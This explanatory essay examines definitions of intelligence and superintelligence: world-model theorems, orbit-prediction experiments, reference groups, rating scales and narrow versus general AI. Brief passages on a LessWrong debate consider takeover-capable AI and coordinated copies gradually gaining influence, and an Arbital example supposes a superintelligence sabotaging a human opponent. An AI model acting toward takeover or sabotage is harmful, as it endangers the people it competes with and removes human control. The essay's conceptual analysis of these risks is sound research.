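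In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into *predicting*, which is working out what one will observe, and *steering*, which is finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the book's online supplement, calls a mind more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. It presents this as an informal definition, because nobody has a good way to count environments or challenges.

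Separating prediction from steering is useful because they need different tests. An examiner can score a weather forecast without knowing what the forecaster wants, but has to know the goal to score steering. For example, a driver who ends up in Leeds has done well only if she meant to go there.

A system can also predict well but choose actions poorly. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can say exactly how any legal move will change the board. In that respect the beginner's model is as accurate as a grandmaster's, but the beginner will lose to the grandmaster, because choosing a good move requires searching through an enormous number of consequences. The beginner does lack a good model of who is winning and of what the opponent will do, and better predictions about those would make the right move obvious. But counting those predictions as part of the model broadens "model" to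 include the answer to the question of what to do. If the word covers only how the world responds to actions, then accurate models aren't enough for success.

It is harder to say whether success requires a model. The supplement describes two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never visited and plan around rush-hour traffic. So an agent with few goals can do without a map. The next question is whether an agent with many goals can too.

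### Does every successful agent contain a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting directly to what it senses. An older result in control theory seems to support the contrary view. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem*, published in 1970, states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

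*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less than its slogan implies. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Its interpreters call this deterministic policy a model, but the policy may be to do the same thing in every state. If a greenhouse stays at the right temperature whenever its vent is half open, a brick that props it half open is a perfect regulator, though it would be odd to call the brick a model of the weather.

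Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the slogan with a stronger theorem. It applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state in full, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. It is given a goal, either a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and picks its actions without randomizing. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

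If all this holds, anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that one of its actions is to toss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. We ask it to either press button A and then get at most *r* heads in ten tosses, or press button B and then get more than *r*. If *r* is 2, a competent agent presses B, since it will almost certainly get more than two heads. If *r* is 9, it presses A. As we raise *r* from 0 to 10, a perfect agent switches from B to A at 7, because it has a 65% chance of more than six heads but only a 38% chance of more than seven. Dividing the switching point by the number of tosses gives 0.7, so we can work out the coin's probability from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or asking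 it about the coin.

With only ten tosses, a perfect agent would also switch at 7 if the coin landed heads 65% of the time. Longer goals give more precise estimates. For the 70% coin and a δ of 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.10 when *n* is 50 and about 0.01 when *n* is 5,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 500 subgoals must encode *P* to within 0.1.

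Rare events are an exception. If *P* is one in a thousand, *n* is 50 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is nearly seven times *P*. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard even if its choices contain almost no information about rare accidents.

Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even perfect choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose the agent wants a light to come on and presses the left button instead of the right. This shows that the left button is at least as likely to work, but the agent would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

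Real agents are rarely good at every goal, so the researchers also tested agents that weren't. They trained them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using experience gathered by acting at random. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about the models recovered from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. This is encouraging for the theorem, although the environment was very small.

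*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to agents that can't see the whole state, provided that they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The result covers even an agent that can't tell any state from any other, because the goals refer to what is really happening, and the agent may achieve one without finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that observed nothing useful could achieve them perfectly without any knowledge of the world. The result also depends on giving the agent unlimited time, so that it can wander at random until it reaches the right place without penalty.

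The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. Vastola's imaginary book of best responses would also contain this information if it covered enough goals, since a reader could work out the probabilities from its answers, but the book itself makes no predictions. Writers on AI use "world model" loosely enough to cover such a book. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. If a model has to be an internal representation that yields predictions, the theorem leaves open whether the agent has one.

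The theorem also does not show that the agent learned efficiently, since it applies equally to an agent that needed an afternoon of practice and one that needed a billion years. And "general" here means able to pursue many goals in one environment, so a program that could bring about any position on a chessboard would count as general even if it could do nothing else. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They cite an earlier result that an agent which copes with enough such changes must have learned what causes what.

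### A network that predicted orbits

The history of astronomy suggests that a system can predict something very accurately without having learned how it works. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very well, but it took Newton's law of gravitation to explain the ellipses and to answer questions about anything other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them.

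Researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million adjustable values to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had not seen, the network's predictions had an R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers tested how it generalized from small amounts of new data. Newtonian mechanics describes a planet's state by its mass, relative position and relative velocity. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 points on orbits with a simple function of those quantities, and briefly retrained a copy of the network on each. If the network had organized its knowledge around these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states, but they often gave similar answers for very different states and different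 answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Given the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

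An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict accurately yet leave out much of what it is modeling. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board, so training did little to make the network learn the rest.

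Researchers disagree about how far the orbit result generalizes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the original network received its data. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not compound, and varied how many past positions the network received.

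With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, these figures were roughly reversed, with the force at about 0.999. A standard kind of network can therefore encode Newton's forces, but the researchers had to restrict it to two positions. That restriction is a strong hint, because Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its last two if the interval between them is short. The researchers also read the force off the network's internal activity instead of retraining the network on new tasks, so they have not shown that it would pass the test that the original network failed.

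The networks that saw more past positions, and encoded ellipses, predicted the orbits better. Fitting a curve to a hundred noisy points is more reliable than working out a force from two points. Ranking these networks by accuracy on their training task would therefore put Kepler's method above Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they did not test this.

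A defender of the model-building definition can accept all this. The original network had an excellent model of where undisturbed planets go but a terrible model of forces, and the definition requires models that also work on new cases. But then a low error rate on one kind of question doesn't establish that a system is intelligent, and someone has to decide which other questions count. Anyone who defines intelligence by success must likewise decide which environments count.

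The orbit experiment is also compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The network had one task and never acted, so nothing penalized it for not knowing what would happen if someone pushed a planet. An agent that had to fly a spacecraft to many destinations would need to know what firing the engine does. Having many goals pushes a system to learn how its world responds in a way that making one kind of prediction does not. The two families of definitions agree best about such agents, and can disagree sharply about pure forecasters and about simple devices that do one job well.

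### When one word has three meanings

An argument that switches between these definitions may fail without anyone noticing, because the definitions can conflict. One critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* claims that the book does this by using "intelligence" in three ways. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Sometimes it means a single quantity that a system can have more or less of, rather like IQ. Sometimes it means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal, which combines predicting with steering.

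The critic's best example is the argument that a superintelligence would rapidly improve itself. It goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence is better than people at every cognitive task.
2. Designing AI systems is a cognitive task, so a superintelligence would design a more intelligent system than people could.
3. A more intelligent system is better at designing AI systems, so its successor would be more intelligent still, and so on.

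Step 1 uses "intelligence" to mean ability at a wide range of tasks. Step 3 works only if intelligence is a single quantity, so that any increase in it also increases design skill. Suppose the superintelligence is 10% better than the best engineers at designing AI systems, and it builds a successor that is much better at chemistry and law but no better at design. The successor is more intelligent in the sense of step 1, but its design skill has not increased, so the acceleration need not happen.

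A commenter replied that there needn't be a single quantity, since a system could improve several abilities at once. This is right, and it suggests how to repair the argument. Step 3 should say that each system can build a successor that is better at *designing AI systems*. This removes the ambiguous word, but the new premise needs evidence. Even if it is true, the gains might shrink with each generation.

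The critic makes a similar complaint about goals. Bostrom argues that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The critic finds this plausible for a system that is only good at planning, but not for one that can do everything people can, including reflect on moral dilemmas and question its own aims. The critic says Bostrom needs this broader meaning of intelligence when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at persuasion, hacking and research.

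This objection is less convincing, because understanding values is different from being motivated by them. Many people have understood moral philosophy well and still done terrible things. A system could likewise write a good essay on why paperclips don't matter and still keep making them. Whether it would depends on what it wants, which isn't determined by how accurate its models are or how successfully it achieves its goals.

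## Above whom, and by how much, is "super"?

Whether intelligence is accurate modelling or success at reaching goals, the "super" in "superintelligence" compares a system with people. If someone claims that a program translates better than humans, a buyer would want to know whether it beats the average bilingual adult, a professional translator, the best translator alive or an agency with forty staff. Each of these is a possible *reference group*, the people with whom one compares a system. The buyer would also ask about the *margin*, which is how far the system exceeds its reference group, and about the tasks, since a program can be excellent with contracts and useless with poems. The comparison also needs equal conditions, because a translator does much better with a dictionary and a week than with a pencil and an hour.

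Definitions of superintelligence often leave open whom a system must surpass or by how much. Bostrom's 2014 definition includes a margin ("greatly exceeds") and a set of tasks ("virtually all domains of interest"), but its reference group is just "humans". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of human beings in virtually all domains, but it gives no margin. Taken literally, this definition would include a system that was 1% better than people at nearly everything.

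*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, sets an even lower bar. It compares a general-purpose system with one representative, rational human player across a set of games. The system is superhuman if it outperforms that player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays in a way that human experts judge below average. A system that tied with the human in 999 games and did slightly better in the thousandth would pass. The low bar suits the paper's aim of proving an impossibility theorem, because ruling out a barely superhuman system also rules out every better one. But it is far too weak to capture what people fear or hope for from superintelligence.

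### Which people?

The best-known attempt to specify the reference group comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate AI systems on a scale of performance. An "emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. (The 99th-percentile level used to be "virtuoso". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, uses the newer name.)

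The word "skilled" makes a large difference to a program's rating. If 100 of a town's 1,000 adults play chess seriously, a program that beats 80 of them and all 900 other adults is at the 98th percentile of the town, but only the 80th percentile of skilled players. The first figure sounds expert, but Morris and colleagues use the second, so they would rate the program as competent.

Percentiles measure rank but not distance. A runner who wins a marathon by a second and one who wins by half an hour have both beaten 100% of the field. The top level of this scale therefore requires no minimum margin, so a general system could reach it, and count as an ASI, without greatly exceeding the best humans. Even rank can be hard to establish. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet it appears on the scale as exceptional rather than superhuman. It won by 3½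 points to 2½, which is fairly weak evidence that a machine outperforms everyone.

The scale also does not specify the set of tasks. A general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that rating. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because generally intelligent people are also bad at some things. They divide systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed five levels of generality in 2025, criticized this division.

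The scale also doesn't settle what equal conditions are. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they think comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids would show more about whether the car is safe enough than comparing it with a driver who has none, because people would otherwise be driving with those aids. An AI system's performance also depends on who operates it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it produces better pictures than most people can draw, but add that it may be only competent in practice, since most users don't know how to write instructions that produce its best results.

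Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, also have to specify which people a system is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult", while some others use the median human. A system could match the median human at mathematics and still be well behind someone who remembers what they learned at school.

### The human and the mouse

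In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

This comparison conveys a large gap, but using it as a test requires a scale that covers mice, people and machines. Suppose the scale gives a mouse 1 and the most intelligent human 100. AI++ begins at 199 if "as far beyond" means an equal difference in scores, but at 10,000 if it means an equal ratio. On most tests hard enough to interest people, such as algebra, the mouse scores zero, so the ratio is undefined.

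Chalmers needs a scale, so he assumes for the sake of argument that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He grants that a critic could deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence. The critic of Bostrom who rejected treating intelligence as one quantity would presumably make that objection.

Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent. An exact copy of the most intelligent human's mind, run a thousand times faster, would be no more intelligent than the original. It would not even be AI+, although it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Other definitions count speed towards "super".

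### Why nothing is twice as intelligent

Chalmers imagines a machine that builds a successor twice as fast as itself and 10% more intelligent. "Twice as fast" means that the successor does the same computation in half the time, but "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning, and neither does "twice as intelligent".

Even simple test scores don't give a single measure of how far a system exceeds humans. If the best human answers 96% of exam questions correctly and a system answers 98%, the system gets about 2% more answers right but makes half as many mistakes. One could call it slightly better or twice as good, depending on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes.

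Chess is a more favourable case, since players have been measuring one another's strength for decades. They mostly use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and the ratings predict what share of the points the weaker player will score:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here *D* is the difference between the two ratings. If *D* is 0, each player expects half the points. If *D* is 400, the weaker player expects 1/11 of the points, or about 9%, and if it is 800, 1/101, or about 1%. So if the human champion has a rating of 2,800 and an engine has 3,600, the champion can expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps from two draws and 98 losses.

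This measures the engine's margin, but not how many times better the engine is. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a player rated 3,600 is not twice as good as one rated 1,800, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. We could call a player twice as good as an opponent if they are expected to score two points for every one the opponent scores, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points. By this convention, the engine is a hundred times as good as the champion. But the convention is a choice, and someone who counted blunders or measured how long each player needs to find a good move would get a different number.

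Chalmers's form of comparison works within chess. An engine rated 3,600 is as far above a champion rated 2,800 as the champion is above a strong club player rated 2,000. Chess ratings can't measure his own example, though, because it includes a mouse.

An 800-point lead also can't serve as a general standard for "super", because some domains don't allow one. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no system can outscore a careful adult. In a game with dice, the weaker player sometimes wins by luck, which limits the best possible player's lead. And a chemist trying to make a new catalyst has no opponent to take points from. A definition that demands a large margin in every domain would exclude every possible system, because people are already perfect at a few easy things. Bostrom's "virtually all" and "of interest" may be enough to avoid this problem.

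### Beating a whole research field

Another way to set a margin without a scale is to name a body of work that the system must outdo. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped to write, does this. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This definition of ASI excludes a single-domain system such as AlphaFold.

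Genewein and colleagues then make the bar for ASI more concrete. The system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, available in 2010. It must also work faster, say in a tenth of the time or less. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 years of expert labour, and the system would have one year to do better. Genewein and colleagues compare groups of this size to entire specialized research fields or large corporations. In 1998 Bostrom declined to count companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, but this definition uses similar groups as the standard a superintelligence must beat.

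The system is compared with a group partly because an ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which could be hard to classify as one system or many. A high bar makes that question less important. Genewein and colleagues define a group's performance as the best that people could achieve, whether through a group of the ideal size or the best individual. This matters because crowds do some tasks badly. In 1999 Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. A system that could beat the crowd but not Kasparov would not meet the bar in chess.

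The date is there because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. If a chess champion may consult the best engine during a game, that engine is no longer superhuman, since the champion can copy its moves. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. They judge that ten years would not be enough to do this with the technology of 2010.

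The experts may still invent lesser tools. In 2020, ten years after the cut-off, AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Its developers had a decade of better computer chips, which the imaginary experts would have to design themselves or do without. But 30,000 people working on nothing else might well have produced something similar. By this standard, a system may have to beat a program like AlphaFold, not just a very good biochemist, to be superhuman at predicting protein structures.

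Nobody can hold this contest, so anyone who applies the definition has to estimate how the experts would have done. This is easiest for problems that a large field actually spent the 2010s working on, and hardest for problems that few people have tried. The speed requirement also doesn't suit some tasks. If a drug's side effects take eight years to appear, no system can observe them in one year. Genewein and colleagues use the numbers to illustrate their definition, and treating them as a pass mark would be a mistake.

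They considered an alternative they call the "human obsolescence" definition. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose a system can prove 90 of 100 open conjectures by itself. If adding 10,000 mathematicians raises the total to 95, people still contribute something, so the system doesn't qualify. If the total stays at 90, the system qualifies, at least in mathematics.

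Genewein and colleagues think this definition would set a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because people working with a powerful system may be able to improve on its results long after it has overtaken people working without one. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years after Deep Blue's victory a strong player with an engine could do better than the engine alone. They also reject the definition because it encourages people to overlook that, even if they could no longer add any thinking of their own, they would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

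Their bar leaves a large gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. No one person is an expert in surgery, contract law and bridge design, so such a system would be better overall than any individual without being better than the best individual at anything. "Better than the best human" could mean either comparison, so a definition should specify if it compares the system with the best person in each domain.

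### A formula for margin and coverage

Imaginary experts can't sit a test, but real ones can. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes formulas for comparing the two. (The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who ranked civilizations by the energy they can extract.) Przemyslaw Chojecki groups tasks into families, such as programming or law, and gives each attempt a quality score from 0 to 1. A group of human experts attempts the same tasks under the same constraints, including limits on cost. For each family, the standardized margin is

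m = (system's average score − experts' average score) / (s / √n)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation of the system's lead, which measures how much the lead varies from task to task. The system counts as superhuman in a family if *m* reaches a threshold, and Chojecki suggests 2. *Coverage* is the fraction of families in which the system is superhuman, and superintelligence requires coverage of at least 0.95.

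Consider an invented system and four families of 25 tasks each. In every family *s* is 0.10, so *s*/√*n* is 0.02.

| | Chemistry | Programming | Law | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's average score | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Experts' average score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Lead | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Standardized margin | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 2? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

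The average margin is about 3.9, nearly twice the threshold, so the system would pass if only the average mattered. But it fails because it is superhuman in only three of the four families, a coverage of 0.75. The coverage requirement prevents a huge lead in chemistry from making up for a negligible one in negotiation, as anyone who thinks superintelligence must be general should want.

Coverage depends on how the examiner draws the boundaries, though. Suppose the examiner splits chemistry into 17 smaller families and the system passes in each. It now passes in 19 of 20 families, so its coverage is 0.95, although it is no better at negotiating. Chojecki prevents this by also requiring the system to reach the threshold in every family, which makes the figure of 0.95 redundant, as he acknowledges.

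A more serious flaw is that the standardized margin is a test statistic, so it mostly measures how confident one can be that the system leads at all, not how large the lead is. In negotiation, where the system leads by 0.01, the margin is 0.5 with 25 tasks. With 400 tasks, *s*/√*n* falls to 0.005 and the margin rises to 2, so the system passes. With 10,000 tasks the margin would be 10. The system hasn't improved; the examiner is just surer that it is very slightly better than the experts. A simple fix would be to also require a minimum lead, such as 0.10, and to use the statistic only to check that the lead isn't due to luck. Someone would still have to decide how large a lead counts as "super" in each family.

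Chojecki's scale adds conditions that have little to do with how a system compares with people. For instance, the system must keep finding new tools and improving itself, and in most families the improvement must not be slowing down. A system that far outperformed every expert at everything but no longer changed would not count as a superintelligence on this scale, though it plainly would for Bostrom.

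### Should "superintelligence" mean overwhelming?

For people who worry about AI taking control of the world, the most important comparison is with everyone who might try to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use two terms. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the online supplement to their book, describes "superhuman AI" as clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though its lead may be mild and top humans may still be better at a few tasks. It describes "superintelligent AI" as so far beyond human intelligence that no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain.

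The book mostly uses the two terms interchangeably. The difference becomes important in its story of an AI takeover, which begins with AIs that are only weakly smarter than people, because Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could cause human extinction without being a superintelligence. (Their "superhuman AI" is a general system, so a chess engine doesn't qualify.)

Writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the word "superintelligence" can still carry the stronger meaning. One had noticed people applying it to systems that are brilliant at some programming tasks but can't stay focused on a long project. He proposed giving up on the word and saying "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system so much smarter than humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outmanoeuvre it. He argued that many of the systems people will want to discuss will be somewhat general and somewhat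 superintelligent, and that people will use the obvious word for them. A clumsy name would better preserve the precise meaning because nobody would want to use it for something else.

Others thought he was giving up too quickly. Bostrom's definition already requires a system to exceed people greatly in virtually all domains, and hardly anyone used to describe Deep Blue or a pocket calculator as a superintelligence. The prefix also suggests a large margin, since Superman is far stronger than the strongest man. One participant saw no reason for people who study AI to change their vocabulary whenever marketing departments or social media users misuse it. But another conceded that, strictly speaking, "super" can mean just "above", so the weaker use isn't simply a mistake.

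A different objection was that "overwhelming" doesn't describe intelligence. Whether an AI can overwhelm people depends partly on their defences, including how well they secure their computers and how many of them can act together. An AI only slightly smarter than the best humans might therefore take over a careless world, while a much smarter one might fail in a well-prepared world. One participant who made this objection preferred to distinguish systems that people could not control from systems that could build one of those if they obtained the resources. Denying resources to the second kind might be enough to contain it, so the two call for different precautions. Someone else suggested the term "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger without making a claim about how intelligent the system is.

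The proposer replied that he wanted the term to depend on the state of the world. If the danger is an unfriendly AI that overwhelms its surroundings, people can avoid it either by not building such a powerful AI or by making civilization more robust. That is a sensible way to think about danger, but it makes the term unsuitable for comparing systems, because an unchanged AI could stop being an "overwhelming superintelligence" if the world's defences improved. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their experts' technology at its 2010 level.

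The proposer also worried that a million copies of a moderately superintelligent system might gradually gain influence, even if a single copy posed no threat. Another participant answered that it is unclear what counts as one system when the copies can coordinate, and that the most cautious comparison is between all machine intelligence and as much human intelligence as people can effectively coordinate. Under that comparison, enough copies can be an overwhelming opponent even if none of them is far more intelligent than the best human.

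## Can a system that excels in one field be a superintelligence?

Even a well-coordinated team of people has no realistic chance against the best chess programs. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has a rating of about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. That lead is large enough to meet any definition of superintelligence within chess, but Stockfish can't read a sentence or find its way across a room.

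Bostrom would not call a system that excels in only one field a superintelligence. In his 2014 book, he says the chess program Deep Fritz is not one because it is smart only at chess. He adds that superintelligence in a single domain could still be important, and says he will name the domain when he means this narrower kind. For instance, an "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering.

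An engineering superintelligence need not be a superintelligence, because the word "engineering" changes what the noun means. "Local" does the same in "local celebrity", which means someone who is famous in one town and unknown elsewhere, rather than a celebrity who lives nearby.

Bostrom also has a looser definition, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in a lecture at Gresham College in London. Under this definition, a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the word "many" is necessary because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. "Many" means fewer domains than "virtually all", but each must be very general, so chess wouldn't count.

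Others make the same distinction in different terms. Morris and colleagues use the category "Superhuman Narrow AI" for Stockfish, AlphaFold and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. This category shares the top performance level of their scale with artificial superintelligence, so the two differ only in breadth. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, from superintelligence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes such programs as arguably "a narrow version of superhuman intelligence".

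According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider divides "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligences and "savants", which far exceed people in restricted applications and fall far below them elsewhere. Her division avoids the common habit of ranking narrow systems below people on a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and that the best chess program could not find city hall. They see no non-arbitrary way to weigh one of these abilities against the other, so asking whether the car or the chess program is more intelligent overall has no useful answer.

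*The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses the word most broadly. It adopts Bostrom's idea of "domain-specific" superintelligence and gives Deep Blue and AlphaZero as existing examples. It also requires such a system to vastly surpass human performance. Deep Blue is therefore a poor example, since it beat Kasparov by a single point over six games, and AlphaZero is a much better one.

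None of these writers uses the word "superintelligence" without a qualifier for a system that does only one thing. They disagree about what to call such a system, but a bigger problem for all of them is that nobody has said how much a single domain covers.

### How wide is a domain?

Engineering is a far larger domain than chess. Someone who designs a bridge has to calculate loads, read soil surveys, draw plans, write specifications and persuade a planning committee. A system that vastly outperformed every engineer at all of this would be domain-specific in Bostrom's sense, but it would have far more in common with a general system than with the chess engine Stockfish.

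Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They replace the division between narrow and general systems with five levels, plus a level zero for systems that can't perform a task in any domain.

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
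| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks | None |
| G.5 | Carry out every human cognitive task | None |

The levels measure how many domains a system works in, but not how well it performs in them. ChatGPT-3.5, which wrote mediocre code and often got facts wrong, ranks two levels above AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in the world. A system therefore needs separate ratings for breadth and performance, and "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense requires a very high rating on both. His "virtually all domains" falls somewhere between the top two levels, since a system could reach G.4 by working in 51 domains out of 100.

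Domain-specific superintelligences could fall at very different points on this scale. A perfect Go program would be at G.1, and an engineering superintelligence would probably be at G.3.

A single field can cover a wide range of subjects. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI moral adviser that would outperform every human moral expert at moral reasoning without being a general intelligence. Suppose someone asks it whether to move her father into a care home. Good advice depends on how his dementia is likely to progress, what the family can afford, which of her brothers are reliable, and what her father would have wanted. Even an adviser that only gives moral advice would have to deal with most areas of human life. Erler and Müller doubt that advice about money, health or happiness requires more complex reasoning than sound moral advice does, so they expect that anyone who could build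 this adviser could also build advisers for those subjects.

The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that the program is not a superintelligence even within its one field, because it does not understand chess better than all humans in all situations. In some well-known blocked positions, called fortresses, one side has many more pieces but can't break through. A strong player can often see that no progress is possible, while engines have sometimes reported a large advantage for the side with more pieces and moved them back and forth aimlessly.

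Whether such blind spots matter depends on what we use the label "superintelligence" for. Fortresses are rare in chess, and an engine that misjudges a few of them still wins the match, so the results of whole games seem a fair measure of its strength. Average performance is less reassuring in medicine. A program might diagnose better than any doctor overall but miss one treatable disease every time, and its average accuracy wouldn't help the patients who have that disease.

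Arbital's *Superintelligent* distinguishes "weakly superhuman" performance, which means beating all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which means beating all humans by a significant margin. "Optimal" performance ranks above both because it cannot be improved. A superintelligence has to perform at a strongly superhuman or optimal level in every cognitive domain. Allowing for optimal performance covers noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could play perfectly but could not outscore a careful adult.

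Arbital adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent. A chess engine can't do this because it can only choose legal moves. A system that also understood people might win at chess by distracting its opponent or delaying his journey to the match. Breadth can therefore be an advantage even in a contest that seems to involve only one domain.

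### Who did the learning?

So far, every answer has depended on a system's competence. Under the model-building definition, intelligence is measured by how well something turns evidence into accurate models. That intelligence often belongs to something other than the program that performs the task, as three well-known systems illustrate.

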